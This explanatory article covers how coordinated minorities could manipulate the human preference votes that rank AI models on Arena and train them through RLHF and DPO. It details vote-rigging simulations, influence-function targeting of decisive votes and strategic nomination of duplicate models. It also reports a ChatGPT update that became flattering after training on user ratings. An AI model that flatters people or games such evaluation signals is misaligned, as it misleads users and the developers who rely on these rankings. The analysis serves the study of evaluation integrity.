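# Can a coordinated minority distort the human votes that rank and train AI models?

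## How votes between two answers become rankings and training signals

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly write answers that can't be checked against an answer key. For example, there is no single correct way to write a letter of condolence or explain a tax rule plainly. Developers therefore ask people to judge the answers. In a preference comparison, one person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Public leaderboards now use millions of these choices to rank finished models, and developers also use such choices to train new models.

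Both uses depend on the rater pool, the people who choose between answers, and assume that each rater reports a real preference. A coordinated minority breaks that assumption by acting together to move the result, while supplying only a small share of the votes or labels. How far it can move the result depends first on the arithmetic that turns single choices into scores, which is nearly the same on a leaderboard as in training.

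### A vote on Arena

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders first called it Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, and the company announced the present name on 28 January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, describes a free site open to everyone, and the site still works in much the same way. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or, as LMArena explained to newcomers in 2025, calls a tie or marks both as not good enough. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the visitor has voted.

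Several rules in Arena's *FAQ* are relevant to manipulation. A vote counts towards the ranking only if the models' names were hidden when the visitor cast it. Visitors may submit as many prompts and votes as they like, and the site draws a new pair of models after each vote. In a separate mode, visitors choose the two models themselves. Arena keeps those votes for research but leaves them out of the ranking.

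According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company began in March 2026 to turn 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and in May it began to count the votes from these users, who had not asked for a comparison. They favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula so that they no longer affect the scores. It could do this because it records the position of each answer and the model used earlier in the chat, but it has no similar record of which votes were cast to manipulate the result.

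### From votes to scores

A leaderboard could simply report each model's share of wins, but a model that had mostly met weak rivals would then look too good. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, takes the opposition into account. It gives every AI model i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

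The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Only differences matter, so whoever fits the scores has to set one of them to a fixed value.

To find the scores, take each vote n, let yₙ be 1 if the first of the two models won and 0 if it lost, and let pₙ be the probability that the formula gives to a win. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, write the loss as

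Loss = −Σ [ yₙ log pₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − pₙ) ].

Fitting means choosing the scores that make this sum as small as possible, which is to say the scores under which the votes people actually cast were most likely. Surprises cost more. If a model had a 90% chance and won, that vote adds about 0.11 to the loss; if it lost, the vote adds 2.30. The pull that one vote exerts on the difference between the two scores is likewise the size of the surprise: 0.1 for the expected win and 0.9 for the upset. At the best fit these pulls balance, and the number of wins that the formula predicts for each model equals the number it had. (A tie commonly enters as half a win for each side.)

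Arena publishes the scores on a scale that comes from chess ratings. It multiplies θ by 400 / ln 10, about 174, and adds a constant. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in the stronger model's favor. A 100-point lead means it wins 64% of votes, and a 7-point lead means it wins 51%.

Three invented models show the fit at work. Each row gives one model's wins over the others.

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Share of its votes won | Fitted score |
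|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 60 | 14 | 62.7% | 1,070 |
| Model B | 40 | – | 280 | 64.0% | 1,000 |
| Model C | 4 | 120 | – | 29.7% | 853 |

B has the highest share of wins, but it won mostly against the weak model C and lost to A by 60 votes to 40. The Bradley-Terry scores put A first. If B's score is fixed at 1,000, A scores 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or 70 points, higher because its odds against B are 60 to 40. C scores 147 points lower than B because B's odds against C are 280 to 120. Multiplying A's odds over B (1.5) by B's odds over C (2.33) gives 3.5, which matches A's record of 14 to 4 against C. The vote counts in this example were chosen to match exactly, which real votes rarely do.

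Now suppose five of A's 14 wins over C had gone to C instead. No set of scores can now reproduce the results of all three pairings, and the best fit is 1,040 for A, 1,000 for B and 862 for C. Changing five of the 518 votes, all on a pairing that people had seldom voted on, has cut A's lead over B from 70 points to 40, even though no vote between A and B changed.

Arena moved to this method in December 2023, according to University of Michigan Engineering (2025). The usual alternative was a running score, as in chess, which goes up or down after each game. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that fitting all votes at once is preferred because it settles on the true values, where they exist, while a running score never does. The order of the votes also doesn't affect the joint fit.

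However, the Michigan researchers found that Bradley-Terry scores were accurate in their tests only when every model had taken part in a similar number of comparisons, and that a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena's current code, which LMArena released as an open-source package called Arena-Rank, addresses this with a reweighting step that the company says treats models with fewer comparisons fairly. Reweighting removes bias from uneven matchups by making some votes count more than others, but it cannot add information about a model that few people have judged.

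Each score also has a confidence interval, the range in which the true value probably lies, allowing for chance variation in the votes. Since November 2025, Arena has used these intervals to calculate a "rank spread" for each model, which runs from its best possible rank to its worst. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. The method is sound for sampling error but offers no protection against organised voting, because a hundred coordinated votes from one person narrow the interval just as a hundred sincere votes do.

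### From labels to training

In training, the voter is usually called a rater and the vote a label. The developer stores a prompt x, the answer a that the rater preferred and the answer b that the rater rejected. A great many such triples then train a reward model, a separate AI model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r, its estimate of how much people would like that answer. Developers usually fit it by minimising, over all the labels,

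−log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ).

This is the same loss the leaderboard uses, with r(x, a) in place of θᵢ, r(x, b) in place of θⱼ, and yₙ set to 1 because a won. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also note that Bradley-Terry models underpin reward training. A rater who ranks more than two answers supplies several comparisons at once. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons.

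The reward model then stands in for the raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, this would drive the model towards whatever odd text happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. With π for the model in training, π₀ for the model at the start and β for the strength of the penalty, the aim is to maximise the average of

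r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

over the answers y that the model writes.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The aim above has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to π₀(y | x) times e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving that for r gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + a term that depends on the prompt alone.

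Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The developer uses the remaining difference in the Bradley-Terry loss in place of r(x, a) − r(x, b) and trains the language model directly on the labels. Under either method, a label flip, where the recorded preference is reversed, pushes the model towards the worse answer.

Leaderboards and reward models share a formula, but a leaderboard estimates only one number for each model, using all the votes. A reward model has to score any answer to any prompt, including prompts nobody has voted on, by generalising from its examples. On a leaderboard, all the honest votes about a model help offset the false ones, but a reward model's training data may contain hardly any honest labels on a narrow subject to offset false labels.

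A vote on Arena can be used both to rank models and to train them. Arena's *How It Works* says the company shares some visitor feedback with developers to help them build better models. When a developer tests an unreleased model on the site, Arena also shares the conversations, under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

### Who does the rating

Besides volunteers on sites like Arena, developers collect votes from paid workers and from users of their own products. These voters differ in what they know, what they get in return and how much freedom they have.

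| Rater pool | What raters know | What they earn | What they can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on a public site | Their own prompt and two answers; model names only after voting | Free use of the models | The prompt, a tie or no vote at all, and the number of votes |
| Paid workers | The task and written guidelines; seldom which model wrote what | Wages or a fee per task | Usually neither the prompt nor whether to answer; the employer limits how much they do |
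| Users of a product | Their own question and which product they are using; seldom the exact version | Nothing beyond the service itself | The prompt and whether to respond; the product decides when to ask |

The table shows the usual arrangement, but some companies depart from it. Meta, for example, had its paid raters write the prompts when it trained Llama 2 in 2023. Product feedback is often a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer rather than a comparison of two, and the developer converts that rating into a reward.

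A volunteer who wants to cheat can pick the subject, skip any vote that would not help, and come back as often as the site allows. A paid worker has to label whatever arrives and is bound by a contract, and a supervisor may spot-check the work. But the paid pool can be very small (about 40 contractors did the labelling for InstructGPT), so one paid worker may supply a larger share of the data than any single visitor to Arena could.

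### What the votes are worth

Arena has grown quickly. In April 2025 it had collected a little over 3 million votes. By the end of June 2026, as its chief executive Angelopoulos wrote in *$100M in eight months*, the total had passed 82 million, from more than 700 million conversations, and the site had over 10 million visitors a month. (The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), published the same day, speaks of more than 10 million evaluations, far below the company's own count.)

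The total number of votes is a poor guide to how hard a given ranking is to move. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models for everyday chat, was based on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. Each vote compares two models, so the average model had about 43,000 votes. A new model may have far fewer, since Arena's policy allows it onto the list once its score has stabilised and it has at least 1,000 votes. A group that wants to raise or lower one model's rank has to outweigh the votes that bear on that model, and most of the other 80 million do not.

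The top models had close scores on that date. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, and the fifteenth-place model had 1,493. On the 400-point scale, that 34-point gap means the leader would win about 55 of every 100 votes against the fifteenth-place model.

Those few points matter commercially. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch a model. Arena earns its money by selling detailed analyses of the community's votes to AI developers and other businesses through AI Evaluations, a service it introduced in September 2025. Its annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December to $100 million by June, although customers pay by use, so this is not recurring subscription income. Yupp, the only other start-up that ranked models by public vote, closed in March 2026. Arena now considers firms that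 hire paid raters, such as Scale AI and Surge, its rivals.

In January 2026 Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised on the round. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as HedgeCo.Net reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The developers with the most to gain from a high rank are also among Arena's customers. This gives Arena a reason to keep its rankings credible, but a suspicious pattern in the votes may implicate one of those customers.

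Arena still bases its text leaderboard on human votes. Since June 2026, its ranking of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, has also used signs such as retries and whether users download the resulting files.

### Telling a coordinated minority from other distortions

Rankings can be misleading for many reasons besides coordinated voting. Oyarhoseini and colleagues cite earlier work on injected votes, apathetic or arbitrary raters, and developers who report results selectively. The distinctions matter because each problem needs its own remedy.

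Careless raters click more or less at random. Suppose A beats B in 60% of honest votes, which gives it a lead of 70 points, and random clicks then replace a tenth of all the votes. Half of those clicks go to A, so its share slips to 59% and its lead to 63 points. This noise narrows the gap between the scores but doesn't change their order. If coordinated voters instead give that same tenth to B, A's share drops to 54% and its lead to 28 points. The coordinated votes have a larger effect because they all favor B, whereas random errors largely cancel out.

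Honest votes can still produce a misleading ranking if the voters don't represent the public. Arena's voters are self-selected, and many are AI enthusiasts, students, researchers or developers. If they like long technical answers more than the general public does, the ranking will reflect their taste instead of the public's. More votes from the same group would make the ranking more precise but wouldn't correct this bias. A single score per model also doesn't show where raters disagree. When every pair of models has been compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks them by total wins. This is much like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores a candidate by how many rivals each voter ranks below it.

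Developers can also tune a model to please voters. Every vote is then sincere, but the model has been changed to attract it. Arena's policy lets developers test several unreleased variants before they publish one, and up to four battles in five may include an unreleased model. OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in the spring of 2025. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for an update, the model became markedly more flattering, and the company withdrew the update within days. Nobody had organised those users; they liked being agreed with, and the training procedure made the model agree with them more.

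A coordinated minority differs from all of these in its purpose, which is to move the result, whatever its members think of the two answers. They may be a developer's employees, its fans or people hired to vote, and one person who controls many accounts can have the same effect as a group. This definition is hard to apply because it depends on intent. A false vote will often go to the answer that an honest visitor would have picked anyway. An employee who sincerely prefers the house style casts the same vote as a colleague who was told to choose it, and only a pattern across many votes could distinguish the two.

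## How far false votes move a leaderboard

A model that has won 55% of 20,000 votes has 11,000 wins and 9,000 losses. If a group casts 500 false votes for it, it has 11,500 wins in 20,500 votes, and its win rate rises to 56.1%. If all its opponents share one score that doesn't change, the model's lead over them in points depends only on its ratio of wins to losses. The false votes raise that lead from 400 × log₁₀(11,000 / 9,000), or 34.9 points, to 400 × log₁₀(11,500 / 9,000), or 42.6 points, a gain of about 8.

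Honest visitors in the same 500 battles would have picked the model 275 times, so only 225 of the false votes changed a result. Reversing about 220 of the model's recorded losses would have raised its score as much as adding 500 wins.

The gain depends heavily on how many votes the model already has. The table shows the same calculation for models that all start with a 55% win rate.

| Honest votes the model already has | Gain from 500 false votes |
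|---|---|
| 1,000 | 112 points |
| 20,000 | 7.7 points |
| 43,000 | 3.6 points |
| 200,000 | 0.8 points |

Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a new model, and models on its text leaderboard had about 43,000 votes on average in November 2026. The same number of false votes can therefore raise a model's score far more in the first days after launch than a year later.

### From points to places

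Most people who look at a leaderboard look at the ranks, and the same 8-point gain can move a model up several places or none, depending on the gaps between models. On Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, 34 points separated the top fifteen models, an average of 2.4 points between one model and the next. A model in that group that gained 8 points would pass about three others on average. Gemini 4 Argon, which was 7 points behind the leader, would take first place. In the earlier example with three invented models, B is 70 points behind A, so gaining 8 points would not move it past A.

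The gain from 500 false votes is also larger than the score's margin of error. With 20,000 honest votes and a 55% win rate, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.8 points either side of the score, and about 300 false votes would move the score that far. With 200,000 honest votes, the interval extends only 1.5 points either side, and it takes about 970 false votes to move the score by that amount. So when there are ten times as many honest votes, a fixed gain in points takes ten times as many false votes, but a gain the size of the margin of error takes only about three times as many. This matters at the top of a leaderboard, where rivals' scores often differ by little more than their margins of error.

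### How much one vote weighs

On a real leaderboard the opponents have different scores, and each new vote shifts all of them a little. An analyst could measure one vote's effect by deleting it and fitting the scores again. Repeating this for tens of thousands of votes is slow, and there are far too many possible sets of votes to test them all. Statisticians instead use a shortcut called an influence function.

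The idea is to give every vote n a weight wₙ, which is 1 if the vote counts and 0 if it doesn't, and to ask how fast the fitted scores change as the weight moves away from 1. The answer is

∂θ / ∂wₙ = −H⁻¹ gₙ.

Here gₙ is the slope of that vote's loss, and its size is the surprise described earlier. H is the curvature of the total loss, which measures how firmly all the existing votes hold the scores in place. For a single model whose opponents stay fixed, the formula reduces to

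change in θ from one added vote ≈ (y − p) / Σ p(1 − p),

where y is the vote's result and p the predicted probability of a win, as before, and the sum runs over the votes the model already has. In the example above, the sum is 20,000 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 4,950. One more win therefore adds 0.45 / 4,950, which is 0.016 points on Arena's scale. Multiplying by 500 gives 7.9 points, close to the exact 7.7. The estimate is slightly high because every added win makes the next one a little less surprising.

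Under the same formula, the least expected results move scores the most. Suppose a strong model had a 95% chance of beating a weak one and lost. Deleting that loss raises the strong model's score nineteen times as much as adding a win against the same opponent, because the loss was 0.95 away from the expected result and a win would be only 0.05 away. Reversing the vote combines the two effects, since it deletes the loss and adds a win.

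In the full calculation, H has a row and a column for every model, so the formula also gives a vote's effect on models that were not in the battle. To test how secure the leader is, an analyst can compute how much each vote adds to the gap between first and second place, delete the votes that add the most, and then refit the scores to check whether the order has changed.

### Two votes in 57,477

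Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, followed this procedure on 57,477 votes that Chatbot Arena had released. Deleting only two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both deleted votes were upsets, in which GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The nearly equal scores of the two leaders, which were successive versions of GPT-4 Turbo, explain the change of leader better than a shortage of votes does, since GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more battles than any other model in the data. Deleting three votes was enough to swap the fifth and sixth models.

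Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to added and reversed votes. On the same 57,477 votes, they changed first place by reversing 3 votes, removing 5 or adding 9. The table compares the two studies. It includes MT-Bench, an older test in which expert judges compared six models on 80 prepared questions, and a set of basketball results that both teams used for comparison.

| Data | Number of votes or games | Removals, Huang, Shen and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals | Additions |
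|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena, images | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena, web pages | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-Bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |

The two teams' figures for removals differ because both used approximate searches. Each figure is the size of a set whose removal changes the leader, but a smaller set may exist. The searches marked "none found" may also have missed sets that would change the leader, because Oyarhoseini and colleagues stopped at 5% of the data and their method appears to add each possible result only once, whereas a real voter can cast the same vote repeatedly. If 46 reversals change the leader on MT-Bench, about a hundred repeated additions should too, which is well under 5% of its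 3,355 votes.

MT-Bench is still much sturdier than the public sites. Changing its leader took 2.74% of the votes, compared with 0.003% for Chatbot Arena's text votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully written questions are the likely reason. They may be right, but MT-Bench also had only six models, and the same study found that rankings are more fragile where scores are closer together. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether better judging or wider gaps between scores made MT-Bench sturdier. The basketball results point towards the gaps. They are based on games rather than opinions, yet deleting 17 of 109,892 games is enough to change the top team. In the two datasets that also had votes from AI judges, neither human nor AI votes gave consistently sturdier rankings.

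Two models with nearly equal scores may swap places on a fraction of a point, so Oyarhoseini and colleagues tried a stricter test, in which the lower model's whole confidence interval has to end up above its rival's. For the text votes, they tested the line between 22nd and 23rd place. Swapping the scores took one reversed vote, and separating the intervals took 12. The number of votes that had to be removed rose from 2 to 19. The number that had to be added rose from 2 or 3 to between 26 and 39, depending on how freely the method could choose their results. Across the datasets, the stricter test took about 13 times as many changes on average.

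None of the lines tested this way separated first place from second, so the 13-fold figure shouldn't be applied to the 3 reversals that changed the leader. The figure does suggest that Arena's rank spread, which depends on confidence intervals, is harder to move than the simple order, but 12 votes out of 57,477 is still only 0.02%.

### What a visitor can't do

The removal studies measure how fragile a ranking is, but they don't show how much effort an attack would take. To change the ranking this way, an attacker would have to see all 57,477 votes, find the two decisive ones, and delete them even though other people cast them. Visitors to Arena can't see all the votes or delete other people's. They can only add votes to the battles the site shows them.

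The ranking also hardly moved when Oyarhoseini and colleagues altered up to 30 votes picked at random. Reversing 30 well-chosen votes lowered its agreement with the original order to about 0.985 on Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when every pair of models keeps its order. The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, so about 15 pairs switched order.

Huang, Shen and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. In their test, votes are removed after they have been collected, during analysis, and the removal need not be malicious. In practice, the site's operators can remove votes, because they decide which ones to discard as spam, duplicates or suspicious voting. A cleaning rule that happened to discard those two upsets would have changed the leader, even if the person who wrote it had no interest in which model won.

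### Votes and battles

Researchers estimate how many false votes a campaign would need by simulating one on old voting records. They treat the recorded votes as honest, add false votes or substitute them for real ones according to some rule, recalculate the scores and count the places gained. These simulations all rely on the fact that people can often recognise a model from its answers, even when the site hides its name.

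*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024), the earliest of these studies and the one with the least data, used about 55,000 votes on 64 models and tested attacks that promoted three modest open models. When attackers cast 10% of the votes and chose the target model whenever they detected it, Llama-2-7B-chat rose 4 places (from 21st to 17th) and Mistral-7B-Instruct rose 7 (from 36th to 29th). The paper reports a rise of 9 places for Llama-2-13B-chat, but the ranks it gives, 39th before and 28th after, imply a rise of 11. With 1% of the votes the results were erratic, and Llama-2-7B-chat fell two places.

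In the same study, replacing 10% of the votes with random clicks moved Llama-2-13B-chat up five places and Mistral-7B-Instruct down five. Random clicks don't favor any model on average, but the three models tested appeared in fewer than a tenth of the battles combined, and with so few votes, chance alone can reorder models with similar scores. The gains of 4 to 11 places are therefore not far above the noise. A 10% share of false votes is also a lot to assume. Zhao and colleagues defend it by saying that the site shows newly released models more often than others, but the three models they tested were not new.

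Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used far more votes, about 1.7 million, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, was a co-author. They assumed that the attacker recognises the target correctly 95% of the time and votes only when the target seems to be present. They also assumed that the site has no protection against bots, which has never been true of Arena. Their main contribution was to count battles separately from votes, since an attacker has to go through many battles before the target appears.

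| Simulated move | Votes the model had | False votes needed | Battles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental), 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), 3rd down to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker votes in roughly one battle out of 65. This matches chance, since each battle includes two of about 129 models, so any given model appears in 2 out of 129 battles. Moving a top-five model by one place took from 163 to 3,125 false votes. GPT-4o required the most, and it also had the most existing votes of the five. Models near the bottom had fewer votes to outweigh and needed, on average, about 30% as many false votes as those near the top.

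If a site watches its traffic, the number of battles a campaign needs matters more than the number of votes. Three thousand votes spread over a few weeks might pass unnoticed, but 206,000 prompts, nearly all abandoned without a vote, are much harder to hide. A campaign needs fewer battles per vote when its target model appears more often. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 prompts to the live site and found that two models released two days later had written 20% of the answers, split evenly, so each appeared in up to one battle in five. A campaign takes the least effort in the days around a model's launch, when the model is easy to find and has few votes to outweigh.

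### Why votes on other models count

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that votes between two other models can also change the target's rank, because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together.

One reason is that if the target is in tenth place, any vote against the model in ninth place helps it, whoever the opponent is. Votes can also help a model indirectly, by changing the estimated strength of shared opponents. In the three-model example, A led B by 70 points, and B had beaten C by 280 votes to 120. If 40 of B's wins over C had gone to C instead, A's lead over B would grow to 80 points, even though no vote involving A had changed. B would look weaker because it did worse against C, and A's good record against C would count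 for more.

Min and colleagues tested the idea on a similar set of about 1.7 million votes covering 129 models. They first assumed ideal conditions, in which the attacker knows which models are in each battle and nobody else is voting. Over 20,000 new battles, attackers raised the target model by about 4 places on average when they acted only on its own battles, and by about 10 when they acted on every battle. In one example, Phi-3-small rose 15 places over about 27,000 new votes, compared with one place when the new votes were honest. Even when the target never appeared in a battle, it gained 5 or 6 places from votes on other models.

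The two approaches look different if the cost is measured in votes. Out of 20,000 battles, the target would appear in about 310. An attacker who votes only in those casts about 310 votes for some 4 places, while the other casts up to 20,000 for about 10. Voting on everything saves battles but uses far more votes, so which approach is cheaper depends on what the site limits. (Huang, Nasr and colleagues call every battle an "interaction" and count votes separately, while Min and colleagues call every battle a vote. Comparing the two papers' headline figures directly is misleading.)

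Conditions in practice are worse for the attacker. When half of the battles hid the models' names, the gain from voting in every battle fell to between 4 and 6 places. Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic trial with trained classifiers, on 25 models and about 23,000 English votes. Attackers raised a model by 5 places on average when they had full access to past votes, and by 3 when they had only the published scores. These figures probably overstate the gains possible on a large site, because the trial was small and the promoted models, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, were old and far from the top. Min and colleagues also found that other users' votes did little to reduce the effect.

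Oyarhoseini and colleagues later compared their influence method with the approach of Min and colleagues on a stream of battles. Neither method could choose the battles, but each could discard a battle or pick its result. The influence method needed about 74 votes on average to move a model across a chosen line, about a fifth fewer than the 92 needed by the other approach. These averages include small datasets and sports results as well as AI leaderboards, so the relative difference is more informative than the vote totals.

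### How the cost grows with the leaderboard

The most recent simulation is by Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, published in November. It is new work on old votes, a public set of just over 100,000 from Arena that covers 55 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The researchers assumed that the attacker can tell the models apart and allowed up to 10,000 false votes, about 10% of the total. (They also studied campaigns that work through the choice of prompts or of competing models.)

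The more careful of two voting methods works out, before each vote, which result would help the target model most. It raised models by up to 20 places, moved 23 of the 55 models up by more than ten places, and brought eight into the top five. A simpler rule of thumb raised models by at most 15 places but brought fifteen into the top five. Small gains were much easier. Rising two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or under 2% of the votes. With the careful method, every model below second place could rise by at least one place, though models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had been in more battles.

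False votes moved some models much further than others. Command R rose from 41st to 21st place, while a few models gained only one or two places whatever the researchers tried. To explain the difference, Fleisig and colleagues ran a regression on eleven features of each model, which together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how far a model could rise. The best predictor by a wide margin was the number of rivals in the 50 points directly above the model. This makes sense because a model gains a place for every rival it passes, and rivals in a cluster are only a few points apart.

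The researchers also varied the number of votes from a quarter of the original total to twice that total, keeping false votes at about 10%. The largest gain stayed roughly the same, so the number of false votes needed to produce it grows roughly in proportion to the total. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this when the models and the gaps between them stay much the same, as they did here because the researchers resampled existing votes to get beyond 100,000. A real leaderboard also gains new models as it grows, and these may fill the gaps between existing ones.

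The proportional rule still gives a rough estimate. If moving a model two or three places takes false votes equal to 2% of all votes, it would take about 185,000 on Arena's text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026. Fleisig and colleagues expect their own figures to roughly hold on Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search.

An attacker who votes only on one model has to outweigh only that model's votes. For a model with the average 43,000 votes, gaining 7 points, the gap between the top two that month, would take roughly 1,000 false votes. If all 427 listed models were equally likely to appear, the attacker would need more than 200,000 battles to encounter the target that often. If the target appeared in one battle out of five, as some new models did in 2024, the attacker would need about 5,000. The number of battles needed therefore depends much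 more on how the site picks the pairs than on the overall size of the leaderboard.

Nobody has published a simulation using a set of votes similar to Arena's current one. The largest simulations used 1.7 million votes from 2024 and earlier, and none of the others started with much more than 100,000. The arithmetic applies to any number of votes, but the number of places a model gained in these simulations depended on the score gaps between models that have since left the top of the leaderboard.

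### The record of real attempts

Evidence from live leaderboards is thin. The researchers mostly avoided voting on the real site because a successful test would have corrupted the ranking. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues ran a program that sent 100 prompts to Arena and voted after each pair of answers, always for a tie to avoid contaminating the data. Arena's bot detection didn't stop it, which showed that automated votes could get in at the time. The test didn't show whether those votes would have survived Arena's later checks, or whether a campaign of thousands would have gone unnoticed.

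Arena knew of the problem by then. Huang, Nasr and colleagues had reported it to the site in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did the same in September. In a January 2025 note in the first group's paper, Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. This is some evidence, because Arena holds the voting records and was investigating the problem with outside researchers. But the statement covers only attempts that Arena had noticed, and it is now almost two years old. Since then, the site has grown from a university project into a company worth billions, and a high rank has become more valuable.

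At least one person, an anonymous Reddit poster, has claimed to have manipulated Arena's votes while betting on the ranking in prediction markets. People who replied put the profit at between $10,000 and $15,000. The claim rests on the poster's own account, and some people who replied doubted it. Fleisig and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still treat false voting as something developers could do and don't report a confirmed case.

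Legitimate votes can also look like cheating. *On the integrity of the Arabic TTS Arena leaderboard* (Rashad) describes an audit of a site where visitors compare computer-generated Arabic voices. On 23 July one model, Audar-TTS-V1-Pro, won 91 of its 92 battles. Even a model that normally wins 80% of the time would do that well by luck in about one in 34 million sets of 92 battles. Users had already complained that the top-rated voices didn't match what they heard, and a proposed filter for suspicious votes would have dropped the model from second place to fifteenth. The reviewers concluded that the votes were legitimate because the model was especially good at Saudi and Gulf Arabic.

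## Moving a ranking through the choice of prompts and entrants

A ranking depends on which prompts people enter and which models take part, as well as on how people vote. Anyone who can influence the prompts or the entrants can therefore shift the ranking even if everyone votes honestly. For example, the model that won 91 of 92 battles on the Arabic voice leaderboard would probably have won fewer with the same voters but a different mix of dialects.

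### Why a third model can reorder two others

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry scores put options in the same order as a Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The reason is that, at the best fit, each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If every pair of models has s votes, the predicted wins of model i are

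s × Σ σ(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where the sum runs over all its rivals j. A higher score raises every term in the sum, so if one model has more wins than another, it must also have the higher score. Each win is also a Borda point, since it records one voter preferring the model to one rival. The proof works only if all pairs have equal numbers of votes, as Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, point out. Arena's pairs don't, although its reweighting step brings the fit closer to that case.

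Under a Borda count, a new candidate can change the order of two others even if nobody changes their mind about those two. Voting theorists call such a newcomer an irrelevant alternative. Suppose 100 people compare models A and B, and 55 of them prefer B, so B leads by 35 points on Arena's scale. Then model C, a slightly worse version of A, enters. The 45 people who like A's style also prefer C to B, while B's supporters like C least. Each person votes honestly, once on every pair.

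| Voters | Their order | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | A, C, B | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| 55 | B, A, C | 55 | 110 | 0 |
| Total | | 145 | 110 | 45 |

Adding C gave A 100 extra wins but B only 55, so A now ranks first even though B still beats it by 55 votes to 45. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the 300 votes gives the same order, with A 92 points ahead of B.

This can happen because the voters disagree in a way that one score per model can't express. A won all 100 votes against C, but from the other two pairings the formula would predict an even match, since A's odds against B (45 to 55) and B's odds against C (55 to 45) cancel out. If the voters had all shared one taste and departed from it only through the random errors the formula assumes, adding C would have made no lasting difference to the order of A and B.

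### Adding models to help another

Fleisig and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect strategic nomination. They tested it on the same 100,000 Arena votes and 55 models as their false-voting campaigns. For each target model, they looked for the entrant whose duplicates would help the target most, then added up to ten duplicates, each with a copy of the original's battle record. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average of the best gains was 2.7.

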